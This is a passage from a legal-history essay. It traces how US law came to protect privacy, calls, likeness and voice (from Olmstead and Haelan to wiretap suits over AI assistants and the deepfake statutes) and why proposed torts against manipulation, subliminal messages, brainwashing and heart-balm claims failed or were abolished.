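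The limits were also fairly clear. Under federal law, interception is legal if one party to the call agrees to it, unless the listener is planning a crime or a tort. Some states, including California, generally require everyone's consent. Under either rule, the court asks who listened and who agreed. New York's 1903 statute on advertising also depended on consent.

The Act originally covered speech but not email or other data. In 1986 Congress extended it to electronic communications and raised the alternative minimum from $1,000 to $10,000. Congress also created separate, generally weaker rules for stored messages, so a message's protection depended on whether someone obtained it in transit or afterwards. It also required a court order for using devices that record the numbers a person dials. The Supreme Court had held in 1979 that the Constitution did not protect those numbers, because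 callers voluntarily give them to the telephone company.

### From telephone calls to location records

That reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave most digital records unprotected, since people share nearly everything they do on a phone with some company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court voted five to four not to apply it to a week of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The majority thought people had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, and that nobody really chooses to share them by carrying a phone. The Court left open whether the police could get records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

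The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, the police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a crime scene. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres. The police then obtained two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally the names of three of the nine, including Okello Chatrie.

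The Court held by six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Google's Location History was far more precise than the records in Carpenter, since it logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within twenty metres. She rejected the argument that two hours was too short to matter, because even a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private. She also found that Chatrie had not truly shared the data by switching the service on, because Google repeatedly prompted people to do so and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise. Kagan compared the records to emails and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. The same reasoning would probably cover conversations with an AI assistant, though she did not discuss them.

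The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the search was legal, which depends on whether the warrant was specific enough and had probable cause at each step. It left open whether prosecutors can use the evidence even if the search was illegal, on the ground that the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Justice Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but wanted to abandon Harlan's test, complaining that nobody knows whether it depends on what people do expect or what they should expect. He would have treated the records as Chatrie's property.

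In a dissent that Justices Thomas and Barrett joined in part, Justice Alito argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google, and that two hours of location data around a public place revealed far less than a week of it would. Alito also thought the Court should not have taken the case, because Chatrie had almost no chance of benefiting and Google could no longer answer such warrants after moving the data onto users' devices in 2025. He is probably right that the ruling will matter little for this technique. But he also warned that it would unsettle the rest of Fourth Amendment law, and the majority's reasoning does seem to apply to many other records that companies hold. Kagan ended with Brandeis's dissent in Olmstead, which she called "famed and vindicated".

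### Wiretap suits against websites and chatbots

Because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, people who object to what companies do with their conversations turn to the wiretap statutes. They favour the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), largely because of its remedy. *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the act was aimed at telephone taps when it became law in 1967, but that most private suits now concern tracking tools on websites. *Extra Large PII-zza* (Privacy World, 2025) explains that victims can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving damage, although those who sue in federal court still need standing. A class action for thousands of customers can therefore threaten a company with enormous liability.

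Under the California act, a party to a conversation cannot illegally eavesdrop on it. Plaintiffs therefore describe the supplier of an AI system as an outsider listening in on a customer and a business, an approach that Holland & Knight (2026) trace in the early cases. Judges disagree about when the supplier counts as an outsider. *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws*, by FBT Gibbons, describes two tests. Under the "extension" test, the supplier is an outsider only if it actually used the data for its own purposes. Otherwise it is a tool of the business, like a tape recorder. Under the "capability" test, the supplier is an outsider if it could have done so.

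Plaintiffs have won several early rulings. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims in *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about Google's AI system for call centres. Six months later another federal judge applied the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. According to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), the plaintiff had phoned Domino's to order a pizza and thought she was talking to an employee. She alleged that ConverseNow's AI system recorded her name, address and card details, and that the company used such calls to improve its product. Neither judge had yet tested the allegations against evidence.

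Companies have done better when courts demanded details or evidence. *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature*, by Inside Class Actions (2026), describes a case that a retailer won because the plaintiff could not show that the chat supplier had read messages in transit. The retailer's expert had concluded that the supplier could not read them in transit. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports on a suit accusing Google of using its Gemini assistant to track people's emails, chats and video calls. The judge found the allegations too vague about what data Google had accessed, but the plaintiffs may try again.

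The California act was easy to apply to a telephone tap, where the eavesdropper was clearly not one of the speakers and listened while they talked. Both points are debatable for AI software, which may conduct the conversation itself and process the words after they arrive. The act's fixed damages still give lawyers a reason to argue for the broadest reading of its old wording. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report suits over voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, reports similar pending claims over ChatGPT and Grok. Because people talk to those chatbots directly, the companies can argue more plausibly that they are parties to the conversation. Even a successful wiretap claim would concern only who received the user's words,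 so it would not address how the chatbot's replies affected the user.

### Forty years from Olmstead

Washington State banned wiretapping in 1909, Olmstead lost his Supreme Court case in 1928, and Rhodes won the right to sue over wiretapping in 1931. Congress passed section 605 of the Communications Act in 1934. Despite these prohibitions, the wider law was not settled until Katz in 1967 and the Wiretap Act in 1968. The Wiretap Act worked better because it made interception itself illegal and entitled people who proved their calls had been intercepted to a fixed sum.

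## How did people gain legal control over their name, face and voice?

The right of privacy that Georgia's judges accepted in 1905 helped Paolo Pavesich, who had never agreed to appear in an advertisement. It helped athletes and actors much less, because they were often willing to do so for pay.

Davey O'Brien was the most publicised football player in the United States in 1938. He posed for publicity photographs at his university, and Pabst, a brewer, bought a copy of one and printed it on a calendar. O'Brien sued for invasion of privacy. In 1941 a federal appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that he had given up his privacy by becoming so famous. A dissenting judge pointed out that advertisers routinely paid for famous people's names and pictures, and that O'Brien had refused $400 from another beer company for an endorsement. Pabst had used something valuable without paying for it,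 but O'Brien had sued over his privacy.

### Why privacy law failed celebrities

Melville Nimmer, a lawyer for Paramount Pictures, explains in *The Right of Publicity* (1954) why the right of privacy was of so little use to entertainers. He discusses O'Brien's case among many others.

Courts often held that celebrities had waived their privacy. Some held more narrowly that people who performed for a live audience could not object to a larger one. A man who had presented an animal act to 35,000 people at half-time in a football game had no privacy claim when the game appeared on television. Most courts also required a use that would offend a person of ordinary sensibilities, which was hard for celebrities to show because advertisers usually present them in a flattering light. New York's 1903 statute did not require offence, but damages still tended to depend on hurt feelings. A court awarded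 six cents to a performer called Bronco Charlie, whose name and picture had appeared in the programme for a bicycle race, after he admitted that this had not humiliated him.

Businesses had a further problem, because people could not transfer their right of privacy. An advertiser that paid an actress for the use of her picture got little more than her promise not to sue. If a competitor also used her picture, the advertiser had no privacy claim against it.

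### Baseball cards and the right of publicity

The chewing gum company Haelan Laboratories sued its rival Topps over photographs of baseball players. Haelan had paid the players for the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell gum, but Topps used photographs of the same players. Where Topps had persuaded a player to break his contract, Haelan could sue for inducing breach of contract, an established tort. But another company had independently signed some of the players and then transferred its contracts to Topps, which was not responsible for that company's actions. To win on those contracts, Haelan needed a right of its own in the players' pictures. Topps argued that no such right could exist, because the law protected only a player's feelings about the publication of his picture.

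In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected this argument by two votes to one. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that people have a "right of publicity" in addition to a right of privacy, and can use it to grant one advertiser the exclusive use of their picture. He wrote that many actors and ballplayers, "far from having their feelings bruised", would feel deprived if advertisers stopped paying them, and that the right would usually earn them nothing unless they could stop other advertisers from using their picture. Frank said it did not matter whether the right was called property, because that word "simply symbolizes the fact that courts enforce a claim which has pecuniary worth".

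A large market for players' pictures already existed when Frank ruled. After *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum Co* (1953) went back to the trial court, the judge there had to sort out contracts for more than five hundred players, many of whom had signed several. But a gum company won the new right, and none of the players were plaintiffs. Frank's ruling was also a prediction of what New York's own judges would decide, and it was wrong. The state's highest court later held that New Yorkers had no such right beyond the 1903 statute, though other states were more receptive.

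### From hurt feelings to a market price

Nimmer welcomed Frank's decision and set out what a full right of publicity should contain. Everyone, famous or not, would have the right and could sell it. Plaintiffs would not have to show that the use was offensive, and fame would not count as a waiver. Damages would equal the value of the publicity the defendant had taken. The press could still use people's names and pictures to report the news. Nimmer justified the right on the grounds that people are entitled to the "fruit" of their labours, and that fame usually takes a lot of time and effort.

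Courts that accepted this approach no longer had to decide how much an advertisement had hurt someone. They could use contracts for similar advertisements to estimate what permission would have cost. In Abraham and White's theory, a proposed tort has better prospects if courts can measure the damages, and Nimmer made the harm measurable mainly by describing it differently.

The new description favoured people whose faces already sold products. Nimmer accepted that an unknown person might recover very little. Under it, Abigail Roberson might have received no more than a model's fee for the flour advertisements.

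### The human cannonball

Hugo Zacchini performed an act of about fifteen seconds in which he was shot from a cannon into a net 200 feet away. At an Ohio county fair in 1972, he asked a television reporter not to film it. The reporter came back the next day and filmed it anyway. His station showed the entire act on the evening news, with friendly commentary that urged viewers to see it in person. Zacchini sued for $25,000. Ohio's highest court agreed that he had a right of publicity but ruled for the station because of the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press.

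The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). Justice White thought that publicity claims threatened free speech less than claims about reputation or distress. People who sue over a humiliating story want fewer people to see it, whereas in a publicity case "the only question is who gets to do the publishing". Zacchini was willing to let the station show his act if it paid him. White also argued that people who could watch the act free on television would be less willing to pay to see it. He added that performers need to profit from new acts if they are to invest in creating them, which is also the reasoning behind patents and copyrights.

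There was little evidence that Zacchini had lost income. The fair did not charge separately for his act, and White conceded that the broadcast might have made more people want to see it, in which case Zacchini would recover nothing.

The majority decided only that the First Amendment does not protect a station that broadcasts a performer's "entire act" without consent. Justice Powell, dissenting, doubted that this test was clear enough even for Zacchini's case, because the station had probably left out several minutes of fanfare before his flight. He feared that editors would drop newsworthy film whenever they were unsure what counted as an entire act, and he would have protected any genuine news report. White called Zacchini's claim perhaps the strongest kind of publicity case, because the station had taken the performance he earned his living from. The decision therefore gives less help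 to a celebrity who objects to a brief imitation or a passing reference.

### An imitated voice

In 1985, Ford's advertising agency wanted the original singers of 1970s hits to perform them in a series of television commercials. Bette Midler's manager refused. The agency had a licence to use the song it wanted her to sing, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Several of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

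Existing laws did not cover Midler's claim. Ford had not used her name or picture. Copyright law allows people to imitate a recording, and nobody can copyright a voice. A California statute protected a person's actual voice, but the commercial used Hedwig's. The trial judge compared the defendants' behaviour to that of "the average thief" but found no law against it.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the state's common law protected Bette Midler's voice from imitation in an advertisement. Judge Noonan reasoned that Ford's advertising agency would not have gone to so much trouble to imitate her voice if it was worth nothing. He valued it at what it would have cost to hire Midler. But he limited the ruling to cases where someone deliberately imitates the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer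 to sell a product.

Midler did not do commercials, so a hypothetical fee was an awkward measure of what she had lost. The same problem arose when a snack company imitated Tom Waits's raspy singing in a radio commercial. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of Waits's award of about $2.6 million. The jury had awarded $100,000 for the value of his services, $200,000 for the injury to his feelings, and most of the rest as punitive damages. A market price had helped persuade courts that these claims were legitimate, but the jurors treated the insult as more important than the missing fee.

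### Can someone else own your identity?

The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman thinks that treating identity as property was a mistake. *The Right of Publicity* (Rothman, 2018) traces that right to nineteenth-century privacy law and argues that people have since become a form of intellectual property. If a person can sell the rights to their identity, as a young singer might to a record company, the new owner can use it in ways that person would hate. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Rothman complains that the right has "lost its way" and is now "stripping people of their own identities". She would keep the older idea that people should have some control over how others use their names and likenesses.

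Rothman also disputes the usual history, arguing that *Haelan* "did not create anything new" (quoted by Marlan, another legal scholar). Nimmer's footnotes give her some support, since they cite privacy suits that an actor, an actress and a dancer won in New York before 1953.

She also complains that the right covers too much. Post and Rothman note that it began with names and likenesses, but that courts have since allowed claims over a racing driver's distinctive car and a robot that merely reminded viewers of a celebrity. Such broad claims can stop people from joking or telling stories about famous people.

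The best defence of the right is still the one in *Haelan* and *Zacchini*. Performers would earn little from their fame if they could not offer anyone exclusive rights, and advertisers should not get for free what they would normally pay for. This is a good argument for letting people license their identity but a weaker one for letting them sell it outright, because a licence can expire.

Other scholars doubt that Rothman's remedy would work. Dogan (2019), in *A Response to Rothman's Right of Publicity*, finds little in Rothman's history to suggest that a privacy approach would have kept the right narrower. Lemley (2019) thinks dropping the intellectual property label might stop people from transferring their identities, but would not settle which uses the law should forbid. He suggests borrowing from trademark law, which aims to prevent deception. Under that approach, Midler would probably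 still have won because listeners thought they were hearing her, but a claim over the robot would have been much harder to win.

### AI copies

Ford needed a skilled singer to copy Midler's voice. AI software can now copy a voice from a short recording. It can also produce deepfakes, which are realistic pictures or videos of a person doing something they never did. Legislators have responded in several ways.

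Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) in March 2024, and it took effect that July. The state already protected people's names, photographs and likenesses, and the act added their voices, including simulations. People do not have to be famous to be protected. Companies can also be liable for supplying a tool whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of someone's voice or likeness.

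**The Take It Down Act** covers sexual images. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), he described a high school student who used AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image and shared it with the school. He said the girl spent a week begging her parents not to send her back. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* reports that Senator Booker objected, which blocked the bill that day. It became law in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated, but it does not let victims sue. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

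**The NO FAKES Act**, a broader federal bill, would let them sue over other kinds of copies too. Donaldson (2026) explains that it would give every individual an intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and make people who produce or distribute unauthorised replicas liable. Senators circulated a first draft in 2023, and the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a revised version in June 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology companies support it. But Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, oppose it. NetChoice argues that the threat of penalties of up to $750,000 would lead platforms to remove lawful content. The bill limits licences for digital replicas to ten years, which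 partly addresses Rothman's fear that people will permanently lose control of their identities.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, tried to get the bill through the full Senate on 30 September 2026. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz blocked it single-handedly. Two years earlier, a single senator had blocked Cruz's own bill in the same way.

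Denmark has chosen copyright law as its model. In October 2026, its culture minister proposed a bill to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without their consent. Parliament still had to approve it, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) presents the measure as a way for individuals to get deepfakes removed under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content. Someone who found a fake video of themselves could then use the platform's existing reporting procedure instead of starting with a lawsuit.

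### Why the deepfake laws came faster

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, and by 2025 Congress had made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes, whereas the privacy torts took about seventy years to settle. One reason is that a deepfake has an identifiable victim. Everyone at the girl's school knew whom the picture was supposed to show, but most people whose telephones were tapped never found out. Victims can also show the image to a judge or a senator. And the basic rule is easy to state: nobody may publish a realistic sexual image of a real person without their consent.

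Legislators had older law to build on, from New York's 1903 statute to *Midler*, so the law seems to have changed quickly partly because we measure from 2017. The music and film industries also had money at stake and knew how to lobby.

The Take It Down Act's simpler prohibition probably helped it pass before the NO FAKES Act, even though the entertainment industry backed the latter. Few people defend publishing fake nude pictures of a classmate, but a law covering every kind of replica has to allow news, satire and films about real people.

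### Is personal data a likeness?

Zahra Takhshid, a legal scholar, wants courts to apply the appropriation tort to personal data. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she argues that "our personal data are our digital personas", so a company invades our privacy if it collects them without consent for its own benefit. Her proposal would give people a way to sue over the collection of their data for AI.

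Appropriation is a sensible choice because it avoids the offensiveness test, which the magazine subscribers in *Shibley* failed to meet. But the cardholders in *Dwyer* had already claimed appropriation and lost. Takhshid's theory would require judges to treat a person's data as a portrait of that person, even when nobody could recognise them from it. It would also need a better way to value each person's share. The data of millions of people may be worth a lot to an AI company, but the market price of one person's data could be closer to Bronco Charlie's six cents than to Midler's fee.

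### From O'Brien to the deepfake laws

O'Brien lost his case in 1941, but the Second Circuit recognised a right of publicity in 1953, and the Supreme Court upheld a publicity claim against a free speech defence in 1977. The Ninth Circuit extended protection to imitated voices in 1988, and Tennessee covered AI copies of voices in 2024. Congress banned nonconsensual sexual deepfakes in the Take It Down Act of 2025. The right of publicity became workable when courts could value it by what advertisers already paid. The Take It Down Act doesn't depend on a price because prosecutors and platforms mainly need to establish whether an image shows an identifiable person and whether that person consented.

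## Which proposed rights failed or were withdrawn?

Courts have declined to develop some proposed rights, and legislatures have abolished claims that plaintiffs had been winning for generations. Most of these failures involved influence over someone's mind, so they are closer to manipulation by an AI assistant than wiretapping or the unauthorized use of a portrait is. Privacy, freedom from wiretapping and control over one's likeness all became enforceable rights, although some took decades. Someone who studied only these three would overestimate the chance that the next serious complaint about a new technology will eventually succeed.

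### A tort without a boundary

In 1894 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, argued that anyone who intentionally inflicted "temporal damage" on another person should be liable unless they had "just cause". He never defined "temporal", and Abraham and White think he may have meant injury to a person or their property rather than hurt feelings.

Under this rule, the victim of a deliberate harm would not have to find a named tort that covered it. The defendant would have to justify the harm, and judges would consider social policy in deciding whether the justification was good enough. Holmes dissented when the state's highest court stopped workers from picketing a factory in 1896. The workers meant to hurt the owner's business, but Holmes thought their goal of better pay and shorter hours justified peaceful pressure.

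New York's judges took up the idea. In 1934 the state's highest court suggested it to a native-born American whom immigration officials had deported after a newspaper gave them false information about him. In 1946 the same court named the tort "prima facie tort". The plaintiff in that case, a music publisher, complained that a tobacco company had arbitrarily left the publisher's songs off its weekly list of the most popular songs.

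Judges then added three restrictions. The defendant had to have acted purely out of malice, so an ordinary commercial motive was a defence. The facts had to fall outside every other tort. And the plaintiff had to have lost a specific amount of money, which ruled out claims for emotional harm alone.

Very few plaintiffs could meet all three. Abraham and White found 1,074 New York cases that mention prima facie tort and examined the hundred that later courts had cited most. Only two of those, the deportation and song list cases, involved a plaintiff with no other tort to rely on. They doubt that appeals courts nationwide have upheld liability on this ground alone more than a dozen times. Lawyers still plead the tort. Between the start of 2016 and August 2018, 244 reported decisions mentioned it.

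Prima facie tort was poorly suited to decision by courts because it had no clear limits. The torts of intrusion and disclosure cover only highly offensive conduct, but Holmes's rule presumptively covered every deliberate harm, including harm from ordinary business competition, and left judges to decide which harms society should tolerate. New York's restrictions limited the tort, but they excluded almost all plaintiffs.

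A narrower tort, interference with prospective economic advantage, did better. It protects people's future business. In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), a Minnesota barber accused a rich banker of opening a rival shop only to ruin him. The judges relied on the general principle, but later courts treated the case as an early example of the narrower tort. At first, liability depended on the defendant's motives, which were often mixed and hard to judge. Courts eventually stopped asking about motive and required the plaintiff to show that the defendant had committed an independent legal wrong.

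### Subliminal advertising

In September 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed the messages "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coke" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for the audience to notice. The psychologist Timothy Moore wrote in Skeptical Inquirer in 1996 that the first press releases reported tests on more than 45,000 people and a dramatic rise in sales.

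The announcement caused alarm because an advertiser with this ability could give people orders they had no chance to resist. Members of Congress proposed bans, but none passed. The broadcasters' trade association told its members not to use the technique. Five years later Vicary admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and Moore thinks Vicary may have invented the study. Surveys in the 1980s found that many people still believed in subliminal manipulation, and that some had learned about it in school.

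During the 1973 Christmas season, a television commercial for a children's game flashed the words "Get it." In January 1974, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, responded with a notice declaring that subliminal techniques were against the public interest. It reasoned that broadcasters who used them meant to deceive, whether or not the techniques worked, so the FCC did not have to show that a hidden message had controlled anyone's mind.

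But the notice applied only to broadcasters, and it gave viewers no right to sue. In 2000 a Republican commercial briefly showed the word "RATS" while criticising Al Gore's health plan. After two senators complained, the commission questioned the stations and closed the matter without penalising anyone.

Many people thought subliminal advertising was wrong, but nobody had a clear injury worth suing over. Nobody could identify a customer who had bought popcorn because of Vicary's message, and that customer would have lost only the price of the popcorn. The FCC had also already condemned the practice in its notice, which weakened the case for a new tort.

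### A hidden message on a record

In December 1985 two young men in Nevada, Ray Belknap and James Vance, attempted suicide after listening to the heavy metal band Judas Priest. Belknap died immediately. Vance survived with severe injuries and died three years later. Their families sued the band and its record company, CBS Records, claiming that the record was a defective product and that the words "Do it", hidden in one of the songs, had triggered the attempt.

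The families had to rely on hidden words because the First Amendment would have protected audible lyrics. The hidden words were "Do it," which means nothing to a listener who isn't already thinking of doing something, so the families had to concede that the young men were suicidal before they heard the record.

In 1989, before the trial, the plaintiffs won a ruling from Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages. He reasoned that people cannot answer or weigh a message they don't know they have received, so it contributes nothing to debate or the search for truth. He added that people have a right to be free from unwanted speech, and that a message they cannot avoid invades their privacy. In 1991 a judge in Georgia adopted this view in a similar suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, but ruled against the parents who sued because they could not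 show that his record contained a subliminal message.

Judge Whitehead heard *Vance v. Judas Priest* without a jury and ruled for the band in August 1990. He found that the record contained the subliminal words, but only by accident, because a guitar chord coincided with the singer breathing out. Moore adds that the sound was not on any single track of the 24-track tape, which also suggests an accident.

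The families also failed to prove causation. Whitehead wrote that the research did not show that subliminal stimuli "may precipitate conduct of this magnitude". The strongest evidence at trial showed only anxiety, distress or tension. He also found that other facts about the young men's lives were enough to explain what they did. Both had a history of drug abuse and came from violent homes, and Belknap had attempted suicide before.

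The families' best witness was Howard Shevrin, a respected researcher on subliminal perception. He argued that people can refuse an order they notice, but mistake an unnoticed one for their own impulse. When a defence lawyer asked before the trial which experiments supported this, Shevrin referred to "hundreds of experiments". Asked to name one, he eventually cited three or four. According to Moore, none came close to showing that hidden commands change people's motives. Moore testified for the defence, so he is not a neutral source, but the judge also found the research insufficient.

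Moore noticed another problem, which the judge seems to have missed. A school counsellor testified that Vance had told her the record gave them a message to "just do it". If Vance had noticed the words, they were not subliminal, and the First Amendment protected them. Anyone who sues over hidden influence faces a similar problem, because a victim who can describe the influence has trouble proving it was hidden.

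The suit failed for lack of proof rather than lack of a recognised wrong, since Whitehead was prepared to let the families win if they proved their allegations. Abraham and White treat difficulty in proving cause as a problem of justiciability. The Los Angeles Times' *Judas Priest Verdict Offers Small Comfort to Music Industry* (1990) reports that CBS spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on its defence. The head of the recording academy predicted that artists would be more cautious about lyrics that call for action, although a lawyer for CBS disagreed.

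### Lies told by religious recruiters

In January 1979, two strangers invited David Molko, a newly qualified Pennsylvania lawyer, to dinner while he was waiting at a bus stop in San Francisco. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no, although they were recruiting for the Unification Church, led by the Reverend Sun Myung Moon. After dinner they persuaded him to visit a farm several hours away, where group members filled his days with lectures, exercise and discussions and accompanied him wherever he went.

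On the twelfth day someone told Molko which church it was. He was angry and confused, but he stayed, gave the church $6,000 and became a member. He left after deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him outside the California bar examination and spent three days talking him out of his beliefs. Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, asked whether the group were "Moonies", and its members denied it until her twenty-second day.

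Molko and Leal both sued the church. For the purposes of an early motion, the church conceded that its members had lied to recruit them, but argued that the lies had made no difference because Molko and Leal knew the truth before they joined. They replied that by then the church had brainwashed them, so they could no longer refuse. They therefore used the brainwashing theory to support an ordinary fraud claim, which requires the victim to have relied on the lie.

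In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the California Supreme Court voted six to one to let the fraud claims proceed. Justice Stanley Mosk noted that experts disagreed about whether brainwashing was possible without physical force. He thought a jury should therefore decide whether it had happened to Molko and Leal.

The court also considered freedom of religion. Mosk reasoned that the Constitution protects religious beliefs absolutely, but not everything that people do because of them. A jury could decide whether recruiters had hidden their identity without judging whether Moon's teachings were true. Liability would make recruitment harder, but the church could still worship, preach in the street and raise money. Mosk concluded that a fraud suit would burden religion less than any of three other remedies: making brainwashing a crime, letting families deprogramme their relatives by force,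 and requiring recruiters to obtain informed consent.

This reasoning depended more on the deception than on the pressure. Mosk accepted that a novice who enters a monastery may also undergo "coercive influence", but the novice does so knowingly. The court unanimously rejected Leal's claim for false imprisonment. She admitted that nobody had physically stopped her from leaving, but said she had stayed because she came to believe that her family would otherwise be damned. The court rejected the claim because threats of divine punishment are religious speech. It allowed claims for emotional distress and for the return of Molko's $6,000 to go ahead, but these rested largely on the same deception as the fraud claim.

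In *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, the dissenting judge, Anderson, would have rejected the fraud claims too. He thought what the plaintiffs called "systematic manipulation of social influences" was simply religious persuasion.

A California appeals court soon applied the *Molko* ruling to the case of Robin George, who argued that the Hare Krishna movement had brainwashed her so thoroughly that she could not leave its temples. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, a jury had awarded $32.5 million, which the trial judge cut to $9.7 million. The appeals court rejected the brainwashing claim because nobody had physically restrained her. The size of the jury's award suggests that ordinary people saw a serious wrong and that the claim failed for other reasons.

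### Fishman and the missing science

In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), Steven Fishman pleaded insanity to federal mail fraud charges and blamed brainwashing by the Church of Scientology. He wanted to call the psychologist Margaret Singer, who had also supported Molko and Leal, and the sociologist Richard Ofshe. A federal judge in California refused to let them testify about brainwashing, finding that scientists had not generally accepted their theory that a religious group could overcome someone's will without force or threats.

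Psychologists had already disputed this theory. The American Psychological Association joined a brief on the church's side in *Molko* and later withdrew it. But in 1987 one of the association's boards refused to endorse a report by a task force Singer had led, saying the report lacked scientific rigour. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected Singer's theory in a civil suit by a former member of the Transcendental Meditation movement.

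*Fishman* did not overrule *Molko*, since a federal trial judge cannot change California's law of fraud. Plaintiffs could still argue that a group had lied to them and then brainwashed them, but they might not find an expert whom a judge would allow to testify about the brainwashing. Courts could not decide brainwashing claims because nobody could offer them a reliable way to distinguish brainwashing from sincere conversion.

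### Lies and overborne minds

In each of these disputes about influence, courts and regulators responded to the part of the complaint that could be described as a lie or a forbidden act. The FCC condemned subliminal broadcasts as deceptive. Molko could sue because recruiters had lied about who they were, and George would have had a stronger claim if someone had locked her in. None of these plaintiffs proved that influence alone had overpowered their minds.

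A court can check a lie by comparing what the recruiter said with the facts. A court deciding whether a group had overpowered someone's mind would have to know what that person would otherwise have chosen, and explain how the group's methods differed from those of a persuasive preacher or a good advertisement. Also, much of what freedom of speech and religion protect is persuasion, whereas the law has punished fraud for centuries.

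The evidence for this pattern is limited. The main court decisions all came within a few years, when the science was weak, so the plaintiffs may have lost for lack of evidence rather than on principle. Whitehead and Mosk both left room for a plaintiff with better proof. If researchers reliably showed that a particular technique changes what people do without their noticing, a judge who followed either of them might let the claim succeed.

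### Suing over a broken heart

American courts once readily compensated people for emotional exploitation. Someone whose fiancé broke off the engagement could sue for breach of promise, and juries could award damages for humiliation as well as lost money. The tort of seduction applied to a man who persuaded a woman into sex, often by promising marriage. The claim originally belonged to her father, but some states let the woman sue for herself. Alienation of affections let a married person sue a third party who had destroyed their spouse's love for them. Lawyers called these claims heart balm torts because the money was supposed to soothe the plaintiff's feelings.

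Indiana abolished heart-balm suits, such as those for breach of promise to marry, in 1935, on a bill sponsored by Roberta West Nicholson, the only woman in its legislature. New York and several other states followed the same year. The main complaint was that the suits encouraged blackmail, because even a false accusation could ruin a man's reputation and so give him a reason to pay. Newspapers portrayed the plaintiffs as gold-diggers, and critics objected that juries awarded large sums for injuries that nobody could measure. Many people had also come to see a broken engagement as better than an unhappy marriage, and some women's advocates disliked laws that treated women as helpless or as their fathers' property.

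These torts had met the preconditions for generations. A promise to marry was a fairly definite thing to prove, juries were sympathetic, and the awards attracted lawyers. But the conduct stopped seeming wrongful as the public came to sympathise with the defendant. A harm can therefore stop being a legal wrong even when courts know how to deal with it.

They also fit the pattern of lies and forbidden acts badly. Alienation of affections did not require a lie. Mosk cites *Carrieri v. Bush* (1966), in which Washington's highest court let a man sue a pastor who had advised the man's wife to leave him because he was "full of the devil". The pastor could be liable for what his advice did to her feelings. The husband did not have to prove that the pastor had overborne her mind, only that the pastor had wrongfully turned her against him. The tort protected the husband's interest in his wife's affection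 and gave her no claim for the pastor's influence over her.

Seduction is harder to fit to the pattern, because many of these suits did concern a straightforward lie. California abolished the heart balm torts in 1939, and some plaintiffs then tried to sue for fraud, arguing that the man had never intended to keep his promise to marry. In 1959 the legislature barred damages for fraudulent promises to marry.

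In 1993 the legal scholar Jane Larson proposed a new tort of sexual fraud. Abraham and White suspect that one reason no such tort has emerged is that battery already covers some of the conduct. They cite a draft of the American Law Institute's latest Restatement, under which someone who hides a sexually transmitted disease from a partner commits battery, but someone who falsely promises marriage does not. A complaint about influence may be easier to bring when it involves a lie, but it may still have no remedy if legislators think lawsuits would do more harm than the lies.

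A few states, including North Carolina, still allow suits for alienation of affections. In 2010, a North Carolina jury awarded $9 million to a woman who had sued her husband's lover.

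## What exactly would a right against manipulation forbid?

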